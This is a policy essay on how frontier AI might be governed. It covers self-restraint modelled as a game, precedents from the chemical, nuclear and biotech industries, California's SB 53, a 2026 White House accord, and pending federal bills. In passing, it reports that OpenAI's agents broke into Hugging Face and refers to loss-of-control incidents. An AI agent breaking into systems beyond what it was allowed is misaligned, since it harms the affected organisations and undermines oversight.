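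Restraint can also hold without a regulator if the companies play the game repeatedly. Let each company value the next round at a fraction δ of the present one, and suppose each restrains until the other races, then races forever. Continued restraint is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A company that races gets 4 now and 2 in every later round, worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if

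3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. The companies can sustain restraint if they value the next round at least half as much as the present one. They might still race, because a company that expects its rival to race does best by racing too.

This result assumes that each company notices at once when the other races. If noticing takes a round longer, a company that cheats gets 4 twice before its rival responds, and δ must be at least about 0.71. Slow detection is realistic because companies train their models in private. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions for its remaining commitments apply. Outside audits would therefore help sustain restraint even if the auditor couldn't fine anyone.

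The fraction δ also depends on whether companies expect a next round. A company that thinks the first developer of superintelligent AI will win permanently has little reason to fear retaliation afterwards. If there are more than two companies, a single one that races can undo the restraint of all the others. The game leaves out the harm that racing could do to the racer, through an accident or a lawsuit. If companies took that harm seriously enough, it would have the same effect as the penalty.

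### The chemical and nuclear industries

Two older American industries tried to regulate themselves after disasters, with very different results. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the main US chemical trade association launched Responsible Care, which required its members to adopt principles and codes on pollution, plant safety and emergencies.

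In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government to compare members of the Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Members improved more slowly than non-members. In a later study with different methods, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. In its early years, Responsible Care had no compulsory outside inspections, and the trade association that ran it did not expel members that ignored its codes. A polluting company could therefore join to improve its reputation and change very little. The association began requiring outside certification in the 2000s, after the period that King and Lenox studied.

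The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every American company that runs a nuclear power plant belongs to it. Teams that include engineers from other companies inspect each plant about every two years and give it a grade. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private annual meeting, and the industry's insurer charges more to insure plants with poor grades.

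Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought it had made plants much safer. The American safety record did improve greatly in the decades after the accident. But the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also tightened its rules, and INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

INPO's inspections and the insurer's premiums gave nuclear plant owners reasons to comply that chemical companies did not have under Responsible Care. Peer pressure also worked much better once the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had shown that it would act. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty, and INPO's criticism then helped to push out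 the company's leaders.

Nuclear companies also had more to lose from one another's mistakes, since another meltdown anywhere might have closed all their plants. They had less to gain by cutting corners, because most were regulated local monopolies and a careless company couldn't take a careful one's customers. In the two-company game, the lone racer's payoff would have been much lower than 4.

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, and a disaster at one would hurt the rest. In other respects it is closer to the chemical industry, or worse placed. The companies compete fiercely for customers, and no American regulator has the power to shut down a dangerous training run. The September 2026 accord provides for outside auditors but sets no penalty for a company that fails its audit. An industry body modelled on INPO would need equivalents of the commission and the insurer.

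### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also penalise a company for keeping to its own limits. Anthropic asked for assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can bar a supplier from defence work.

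Courts have disagreed about the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

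The government has a reasonable argument. An army that depends on a model has reason to worry if the supplier can change how the model behaves, and voters choose governments, not AI companies, to decide how to fight. But in terms of the two-company game, the Pentagon penalized restraint, and other developers will have noticed what happened to Anthropic when it insisted on its limits.

Companies had already been relaxing such limits without being forced to. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic's two remaining limits cover only its own models, so the Pentagon can buy from a developer that asks for fewer assurances. If Congress banned the uses those limits prohibit, the ban would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

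## Whether interim safeguards delay or prepare permanent rules

In the cost model, whether an interim safeguard is worth adopting depends partly on how likely it is to block the permanent rules that should follow. Nobody has measured that chance for frontier AI. But economists and political scientists have studied similar promises by companies in other industries, and California has already turned some AI companies' promises into law.

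Some people worry that stopgaps crowd out permanent laws by relieving the pressure to pass them. In their view, once companies have promised something, voters and legislators turn to other problems, and the companies get to define reasonable practice. Others think stopgaps help prepare permanent laws because companies and officials learn how to test models and report incidents, the faults in weak rules become clear before anyone makes them permanent, and legislators get something to codify.

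| | If stopgaps crowd out law | If stopgaps are stepping stones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When companies make promises | When a law looks likely | When they or officials notice a new risk |
| What happens to bills afterwards | They stall, and opponents cite the promises | They advance, and supporters cite the promises |
| What a law contains | No more than leading companies already do | Existing practice at first, then more |
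| What companies do once the threat of law has passed | They relax | They carry on or improve |
| What companies that keep their promises want | No law | A law that also binds their competitors |

A law that copies existing practice is consistent with interim safeguards either delaying or preparing permanent rules, so the later history matters more. It is also hard to know what legislators would have done without the interim safeguard. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, points out that governments may use voluntary agreements as weak tools when political opposition rules out stronger ones, such as an environmental tax. In that case, the agreement did not displace a law, because none would have passed.

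### Promises made to head off a law

Self-regulation may be a potent way for an industry to forestall government rules, according to Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, because companies can show legislators that they are able to police themselves. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, built a model of this with three stages:

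1. Companies decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily.
2. Members of the public see the cut and decide whether to organise and lobby for a law, which takes money and effort.
3. If they organise, the government sets a compulsory standard, with both sides trying to influence it.

Suppose, for example, that a law would reduce pollution by an amount worth 10 to the public, and that campaigning for it would cost the public 4. If companies do nothing, a campaign would leave the public 10 − 4 = 6 better off, so people organise. But if companies voluntarily make a cut worth 6, a campaign could gain only another 4, which is no more than it costs, so people don't organise and no law passes.

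The companies' promise crowds out the law, but the public loses nothing because it gets 6 either way. The companies pay for a smaller cut than the law would have required. Maxwell and colleagues found conditions under which self-regulation leaves everyone at least as well off, once the costs of influencing policy are counted. Companies can promise less when a campaign would cost the public more. If the campaign would cost 9 instead of 4, a cut worth only 1 is enough to prevent it.

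To test the model, Maxwell and colleagues compared toxic releases from factories across American states in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases more where membership was higher. This is decent evidence that pressure reduces pollution, but weaker evidence about why companies made the cuts. People who join conservation groups also buy products, work in factories and complain to the local newspaper, and a company might have been responding to any of that.

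The good result also depends on the public knowing what it is getting. Suppose the companies promise a cut worth 6 but deliver only 3, and nobody can tell. The public does not campaign and gets 3, when a campaign would have given it 6. American factories had to report their toxic releases to the government, so outsiders could check. Frontier developers publish much less, for example about how well they protect their model weights.

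The public also loses if companies can weaken the promise later. In the model, people can respond by organising, but a campaign that has disbanded may be hard to restart, and the companies could then get away with doing less than before. This is a concern for safety frameworks because Anthropic removed its duty to pause and OpenAI gave itself a way to adjust its requirements.

### What happens after the threat has worked

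Political scientists use the term "shadow of hierarchy" for the threat that government will legislate, and often treat this threat as a condition for self-regulation to work. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Heritier and Sandra Eckert studied voluntary environmental agreements in the European plastics and paper industries. The threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves, but once the agreements had headed off legislation, the companies carried them out under only a weak threat. The two industries then performed differently, which Heritier and Eckert attribute to differences in market incentives.

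Self-regulation works best under a credible threat of law, but a successful promise tends to remove that threat. A company's behaviour then depends more on whether keeping the promise is profitable. Some recycling is profitable anyway, for instance, because paper mills can use waste paper as a raw material. Much of the safety work at a frontier developer doesn't bring such a return, at least in the short run.

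A credible threat to legislate sometimes fails even while it lasts. Niclas Meyer examined self-regulation in intermodal transport, which moves the same freight containers by lorry, train and ship. Companies believed the European Commission's threat, and EU institutions had considerable control over the private process, but the threat didn't have the predicted effect, which Meyer found puzzling. Legislators therefore can't assume that threatening an industry will produce a usable standard.

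### From company frameworks to California's SB 53

California's law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks is the clearest case so far of a voluntary AI practice becoming compulsory. Individual companies adopted the practice first, starting with Anthropic in September 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies formally promised to develop and publish frameworks for severe risks, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53*.

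State senator Scott Wiener was already trying to go further. The legislature passed his bill SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that rules should rest on empirical evidence and be able to change with the technology. He then asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to advise the state. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, without endorsing a particular bill.

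Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and used it to carry out several of these recommendations. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a briefing for state senators, describes both bills, and the differences are large:

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Developer must adopt one before training | Developer must write, publish and follow one |
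| Outside checks | Compulsory audits | No audits, but the framework must describe any use of outside assessors |
| Shutdown mechanism | Required | Not required |
| Models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | No release | No ban |
| Oversight | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing Office of Emergency Services |

Legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53 in September 2025. Technology companies had opposed similar requirements elsewhere as too burdensome, according to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*.

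The legislators openly borrowed from industry practice. In the text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they found that major developers had already made published frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. The law requires developers' frameworks to cover subjects familiar from the companies' own documents, such as measures to reduce risk, the security of model weights and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which each company still chooses for itself. It also adds a legal duty to follow the framework and a ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

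A company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic wrote that the law would stop companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly". That is accurate, but companies can still abandon them openly. Anthropic publicly replaced its own duty to pause in February 2026, when the law was in force.

Anthropic now keeps its compliance framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and may go beyond the law or differ from it. California's duty to follow a published framework seems to apply to the compliance document. If so, a company can keep its most demanding promises out of the document the state enforces, although a false claim about them might still break the ban on misleading statements.

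Most supporters of SB 53 came from outside the AI industry. Three advocacy groups, Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, sponsored it. Unions, Common Sense Media and the University of California backed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations opposed it. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, around the time legislators dropped the audits. Anthropic said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* quotes a company representative who had "mixed feelings" about the earlier bill, SB 1047, but liked that SB 53 treats small and large companies differently.

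Supporters used the voluntary promises as an argument for the law, as the stepping-stone claim predicts. It is hard to call a rule unworkable when the largest companies already claim to follow it. The Secure AI Project and its allies told senators that the requirements were minimal compared with what companies were already doing. *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, described the bill as codifying voluntary commitments so that all developers would compete on equal terms.

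But the same argument, that the bill required little more than current practice, also kept it from requiring much more. The crowding-out claim therefore looks right about the content of SB 53, though wrong about whether a law would pass. Even so, the promises may not be what weakened it. The legislature had passed the much stronger SB 1047 a few months after the Seoul summit, so the frameworks hadn't satisfied legislators. A veto and industry opposition to audits explain the weaker text well enough.

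Later events favour the claim that interim safeguards prepare the way for permanent rules. When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York then set a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, and Illinois required the outside audits that California had dropped ten months earlier.

Years of practice under the voluntary frameworks had trained people at the companies but did less to prepare the state to enforce a law. California's Department of Justice expected to need eight new positions, at about $2 million a year, and said it couldn't absorb the cost.

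### How people received the September 2026 accord

The White House accord could follow the same path, since its text mentions codifying its four layers of control. Its signatories and supporters disagreed about whether codification would be necessary. Basu read David Sacks as treating the job as done. Dario Amodei, however, called the accord only "a start" and told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

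Londono, at the Cato Institute, called the accord, also titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, "in many ways a positive step" but thought that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission writing for the Brookings Institution, objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

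Critics who make this argument can still accept the four layers. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) had responded in July to a similar offer by AI executives to share oversight with governments through common standards. It recommended accepting the offer if government and civil society took part and someone could enforce the results. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

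Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, was more hostile to the accord. She compared it to social media companies' promises a decade earlier to police themselves, and said it would be "an enormous mistake to repeat that playbook" (ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026)). Khan wants Congress to legislate, as it did for railways, medicines and nuclear power. Her comparison is a fair warning about delay, but it doesn't show that the promises caused the delay, since Congress might not have regulated social media even without them.

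Research on the shadow of hierarchy gives a reason to expect little from the accord. On the day he published it, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and ruled out supporting calls for "guardrails". Companies that believed him had little reason to fear new federal rules. State laws, lawsuits and public anger about the recent break-ins still gave them reasons to make a gesture, but they could satisfy Trump with steps that some of them were already taking. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord and a committee of about ten people to watch over the enterprise, but the accord doesn't give them the powers they would need to act against a company's wishes.

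Lyon's explanation fits the facts better than the idea that the accord crowded out a federal law, because the accord is the sort of weak tool that a government uses when it won't accept a stronger one. An AI bill stalled in the Senate on the day of the signing, but the opposition was much older. In March, the White House had asked Congress not to create a new rulemaking body. In May, after Trump shelved a draft executive order on frontier AI, a writer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concluded that voluntary measures were the upper limit of the administration's policy.

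The accord could still crowd out a law later. Good evidence of this would be that legislators who would otherwise support binding audits start voting against them because the companies have already promised audits. If a bill instead copies the four layers and adds an enforcer, the accord will have helped prepare the law, whatever its signatories intended.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists faced a similar choice in the 1970s, and the results are now known. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a modified bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including those that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or genes from animal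 viruses.

Their moratorium was a well-designed interim safeguard. The letter asked scientists to wait until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them. It also proposed an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines. The NIH set up the committee within months. As far as anyone knows, scientists observed the moratorium.

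About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most experiments could resume under precautions matched to the risk, and that a few should still wait. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The NIH turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

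Scientists funded by the NIH had to follow the guidelines or risk losing their funding. Other federal funders adopted the guidelines, but private companies could ignore them. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to close this gap. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a new national commission to regulate the research, while Representative Paul Rogers would have given the job to the federal health department.

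Many scientists had been ready to accept a federal law, partly because it might override stricter local ones. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had delayed riskier work at Harvard and MIT in 1976 and then passed its own ordinance. But scientists turned against the bills as they read them and lobbied hard to stop them. They argued that the guidelines were working and that new experiments made the danger look smaller. Specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. Kennedy abandoned his bill that autumn, and no federal statute passed.

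Opponents of the bills could point to an existing stopgap, so the episode partly fits the crowding-out claim. But the guidelines and the reassuring evidence arrived at nearly the same time, and either alone might have stopped the bills. The guidelines also helped prepare city and state rules. Cambridge made them compulsory for laboratories in the city, with some additions, and New York and Maryland passed laws that drew on them.

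The NIH began to relax its rules in 1978 as confidence grew, but it still maintains them. The stopgap has lasted about half a century without a statute of its own. In that time, biologists have made recombinant DNA routine without causing the epidemic they feared. The lack of a laboratory safety statute seems to have done little harm, mainly because the risk turned out to be lower than people had thought. If the pessimists had been right, the exemption for private companies could have been disastrous.

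The NIH could also punish scientists by withdrawing their funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without the required approval, and the NIH took away some of his grants. Nobody in Washington has that power over frontier developers, which raise their money from investors and customers. The evidence about risk is also moving differently. Within three years of the moratorium, biologists' experiments made an escaped germ look less likely, while tests of AI hacking have repeatedly found models more capable than the testers expected.

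### Conditions that favour each outcome

On this evidence, companies' promises are most likely to crowd out law when they end the threat of legislation that produced them, as happened in the European industries that Heritier and Eckert studied. In California, the threat persisted after the companies' promises and the governor's veto because Wiener introduced another bill within four months and the governor had commissioned a report that provided material for it. Whether someone is still working on a law a year after companies sign matters more than how strong the threat was when they signed.

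Outside checks matter because they let voters see what companies are doing. Voters can then start campaigning again when a promise fails, so a voluntary arrangement may serve them about as well as a law. Without that visibility, companies can stop a law by promising much more than they deliver. Publishing frameworks helps a little, but independent audits would help more, so it is unfortunate that audits were the part California's legislators gave up.

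Good practices are also easier to write into law when only some companies already pay for them. A developer that pays for testing gains from a law that makes its competitors pay too, as Anthropic's support for SB 53 suggests. But such a company will prefer a law close to what it already does. That preference can change, since Amodei has now proposed compulsory testing and outside evaluators inside companies. Still, legislators who wait for a company to endorse each step will move at the company's pace.

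The states meet these conditions better than the federal government does. Several have legislators who keep returning to the subject, and each new law gives the next state a text to improve. The threat of a binding federal law was weak before the accord and still weak when it was signed. A federal stopgap is more likely to stand in for a law that nobody could pass than to delay one that was coming.

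## How much political agreement a lasting institution needs

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026. Yet most Americans want rules, the heads of the largest developers have said the industry should slow down, and members of both parties have written bills. This support may not amount to a consensus.

Political consensus here means that enough of the people who can block a measure agree to it for it to be adopted and stay in force. People can agree that AI is dangerous without agreeing on who should control it, and legislators can't write a statute until they settle the second question.

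### Who has to agree, and for how long

A bill in the United States needs a majority in the House of Representatives and the president's signature to become law. It usually also needs the support of 60 of the 100 senators, because a smaller majority can't end debate. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can still pass it with two-thirds of each house. If every member votes, a veto therefore raises the requirement from 60 senators to 67 and from 218 representatives to 290.

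The hurdles to passing a bill also protect it once it becomes law. Opponents usually need the House, 60 senators and the president to repeal it, so supporters can save it with any one of a House majority, 41 senators or a president whose veto holds. Creating an institution therefore takes much more agreement than keeping it. But the hurdles protect only the text of the law, not its enforcement or funding.

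The public, experts and companies have no vote in Congress, but they can make those majorities easier or harder to assemble. In 2026 all of them agreed more about the problem than about the remedy:

| Group | Is there a problem? | What should be done? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Mostly yes | Favours safety rules in general, but polls rarely ask about particular institutions |
| Experts | Mostly yes, but they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is | Divided between resilience, compulsory testing and a halt |
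| Legislators | Many in both parties say yes, but some leaders think the fears are overstated | Divided over state laws, the department in charge and who sets the standards |
| Frontier developers | Their leaders say yes | Companies have published their own plans |

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, according to Fatima Faisal Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology. Amodei then proposed compulsory testing and waiting periods in the autumn.

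### What polls measure

In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, surveyed 3,128 American adults. Eighty percent preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if this meant fewer rules. Large majorities of both Democrats and Republicans chose the rules.

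In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Of 5,410 adults, 58% said not far enough. So did 56% of about 1,000 AI experts surveyed separately, although the experts were far more optimistic than the public about what AI would do for the country. But 62% of the public and 53% of the experts had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively.

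Pew's results show why people who agree on the problem may not support an institution to address it. Someone can want stricter rules and still distrust any agency that Congress is likely to create. The Gallup question mentions one drawback, slower development, but leaves out higher prices, government access to private systems and the possibility that China would take the lead. Many respondents might have answered differently if the question had mentioned China, the objection Trump and Speaker Johnson raise most often.

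Both surveys were done before the Hugging Face break-in, which has probably increased public concern, and they don't show how much people care. A legislator can safely ignore a policy that 80% of voters favour if almost none of them will change their vote over it, but a company with billions of dollars at stake will notice how that legislator votes.

### Whether to build before people agree

Those who argue for securing agreement first say that an institution without it lacks legitimacy, so the losing side will treat it as the other party's project and abolish it at the first chance. This is roughly what happened to Biden's executive order. A regulator also depends on cooperation from companies, which have less reason to invest in complying with rules they expect to disappear. Negotiating with opponents can also expose mistakes in a bill, though Moe's account of agency design suggests that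 opponents will also ask for provisions that make the agency work badly.

A law that passes with broad support in the legislature may still not last if the people who must pay for it object. In 1988 the US Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, which protected older people from very large medical bills, by 328 votes to 72 in the House and 86 to 11 in the Senate. Better-off pensioners had to pay for much of it through a new charge, though many of them already had similar insurance. They protested, and Congress repealed most of the law the following year.

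The Affordable Care Act of 2010 received no Republican votes on final passage. Republicans campaigned against it for years, and in 2017 they controlled both houses and the presidency. Their repeal bill still failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51, partly because the law had built support by providing insurance to millions of people. Congress did remove the tax penalty for people without insurance, which had few defenders.

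An AI safety agency would have no such beneficiaries, so it would have to rely on groups that use its work, such as auditors, insurers, hospitals and the companies that have already paid to comply.

The political scientist John Kingdon gave another reason not to wait in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three "streams" that run largely separately: problems that officials notice, policies that specialists develop, and politics, such as elections and changes in public mood. A major change becomes likely when all three come together. Kingdon called this a policy window, which usually closes quickly. The public loses interest, the officials who cared leave, or people take some action and feel that they have dealt with the problem. Specialists therefore need a proposal ready before the window opens.

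If Kingdon is right, broad agreement may peak just after a crisis and then decline, rather than build steadily. A government that waits for more agreement could therefore lose some of what it already has. But laws written in a crisis can be bad, and fear makes it harder to object to them.

A simple calculation shows how much the risk of repeal matters. Suppose a law would be useful for the next ten years. Supporters can pass it narrowly now, with a probability *r* that opponents repeal it after four years. Or they can wait three years for broad agreement, which arrives with probability *q* and makes the law safe from repeal. Passing it now gives an average of 10(1 − *r*) + 4*r* = 10 − 6*r* years of protection, while waiting gives 7*q*.

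If repeal is as likely as not, acting now gives 7 years on average, and waiting can match that only if agreement is certain to arrive. Even if repeal is certain, acting now gives 4 years, and waiting is better only if the chance of agreement, *q*, is above 4/7 (about 57%). So the risk of repeal by itself is a fairly weak reason to wait. Stronger objections are that the narrow law might be a bad one, or that its failure might discredit the next attempt.

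In Washington this choice is partly theoretical, because the Senate's 60-vote rule makes it hard to pass a law with a narrow majority. The choice is more realistic for a state governor whose party controls the legislature, or for a British government with a majority.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act less than a year later, on 1 August 1946. Almost everyone in Congress agreed that the government had to control atomic energy, but they disagreed sharply about who in the government should do so.

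In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that the War Department had prepared. It proposed a part-time commission on which military officers could serve, and severe penalties for breaking secrecy. Many scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that had built the bomb, feared permanent military control of their research and lobbied against the bill. Truman withdrew his support. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that proposed a full-time civilian commission.

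News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada then strengthened the case for a military role. Senator Arthur Vandenberg helped broker a compromise in which civilians would run the commission and a military liaison committee could object to its decisions. Members of the House tightened the secrecy rules. The final law put five civilian commissioners, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, in charge of a government monopoly over fissionable material and the plants that made it. It also created a joint congressional committee to oversee the commissioners.

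Some parts of the system Congress created in 1946 have lasted for eighty years. A civilian department still designs and builds American nuclear weapons, and secret nuclear information is still a separate legal category. Other parts needed correction fairly soon. The 1946 law stopped the United States from sharing atomic information even with Britain, which had helped to develop the bomb, and Congress loosened that rule in the 1950s. In 1954 Congress also let private companies build and operate reactors under licence.

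The 1954 change gave the Atomic Energy Commission two conflicting jobs, promoting the nuclear industry and regulating its safety. By the early 1970s critics, including some of the commission's own scientists, argued that it was playing down doubts about whether emergency cooling systems would work. In 1971 a federal court found that the commission had not properly followed environmental law. After the 1973 oil embargo, Congress also wanted one agency to research every source of energy. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and weapons work to another agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

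By Lewis's method of counting, the commission ended after 28 years. Its functions continued, and regulation probably improved once the regulator no longer had to promote the industry. The case supports acting while legislation is politically possible and correcting the design later. But legislators had advantages in 1946 that they lack with AI. The government already owned the factories, the materials and the weapons, so there were no investors to resist a takeover, and after Hiroshima nobody could deny that the danger was real.

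### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal on frontier AI comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June 2026 they and four colleagues, two from each party, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would establish CAISI, the federal testing office, by statute, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it charge fees and pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale. Authorisation does not itself provide money, so Congress would still have to appropriate CAISI's funding each year.

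Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire an outside auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework and also whether the framework was good enough, which Illinois's auditors mostly don't have to judge. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" and argued that it would turn the existing minimum set by the states into a federal maximum. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) described the draft as the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported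 opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

The sponsors dropped the draft's long sections on jobs, education and research and announced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 21 July, the day the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill is a very good example of Kingdon's policy that is ready when a problem appears. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, cited the incident in her statement, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan published.

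The new bill is stronger in several ways, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write rules, receive incident reports and license the auditors. The bill defines a large developer as a company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The June draft required $500 million in revenue, so it would have missed a well-funded laboratory with little revenue.

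The secretary of commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the secretary could renew a final order only after finding again that the model posed such a risk. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. No American official now has a comparable power designed for frontier AI.

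The bill would have made OpenAI's duty to report the July break-in much clearer. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post on the bill, points out that three of the four triggers don't require any harm. The deadline for reports fell from 15 days to 72 hours. The emergency power is harder to use and might not cover a break-in like July's, because it requires a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

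The standard for auditors has a different weakness. Auditors would have to judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can measure that risk with any confidence, so two honest auditors could easily reach opposite conclusions, and the company chooses which auditor to use.

### The price of agreement on state laws

Obernolte and Trahan also narrowed their preemption clause. States could keep their rules on AI use, children and government purchasing, but could not impose their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. According to Trahan's office, the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies, said the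 narrower clause should "inspire confidence".

But the June clause would have expired after three years, and the summary of the July bill mentions no end date. Under the July bill, California, New York and Illinois would keep more of their powers but could lose their frontier safety rules permanently. That makes the quality of the federal replacement much more important.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The June draft had protected employees from retaliation, so the sponsors gained support on one subject while giving up something on another. In November Trahan was still revising the proposal.

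Other legislators reject preemption altogether. On 19 November Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, and would create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could add stricter rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

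The SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act impose fairly similar federal duties and differ mainly in how they treat the states. Both have Republican and Democratic sponsors, so party doesn't explain the difference. A coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen set out basic conditions in a September letter to Senate leaders, including a federal minimum that states could exceed. A company that wants a single national rule has little reason to support a bill on those terms.

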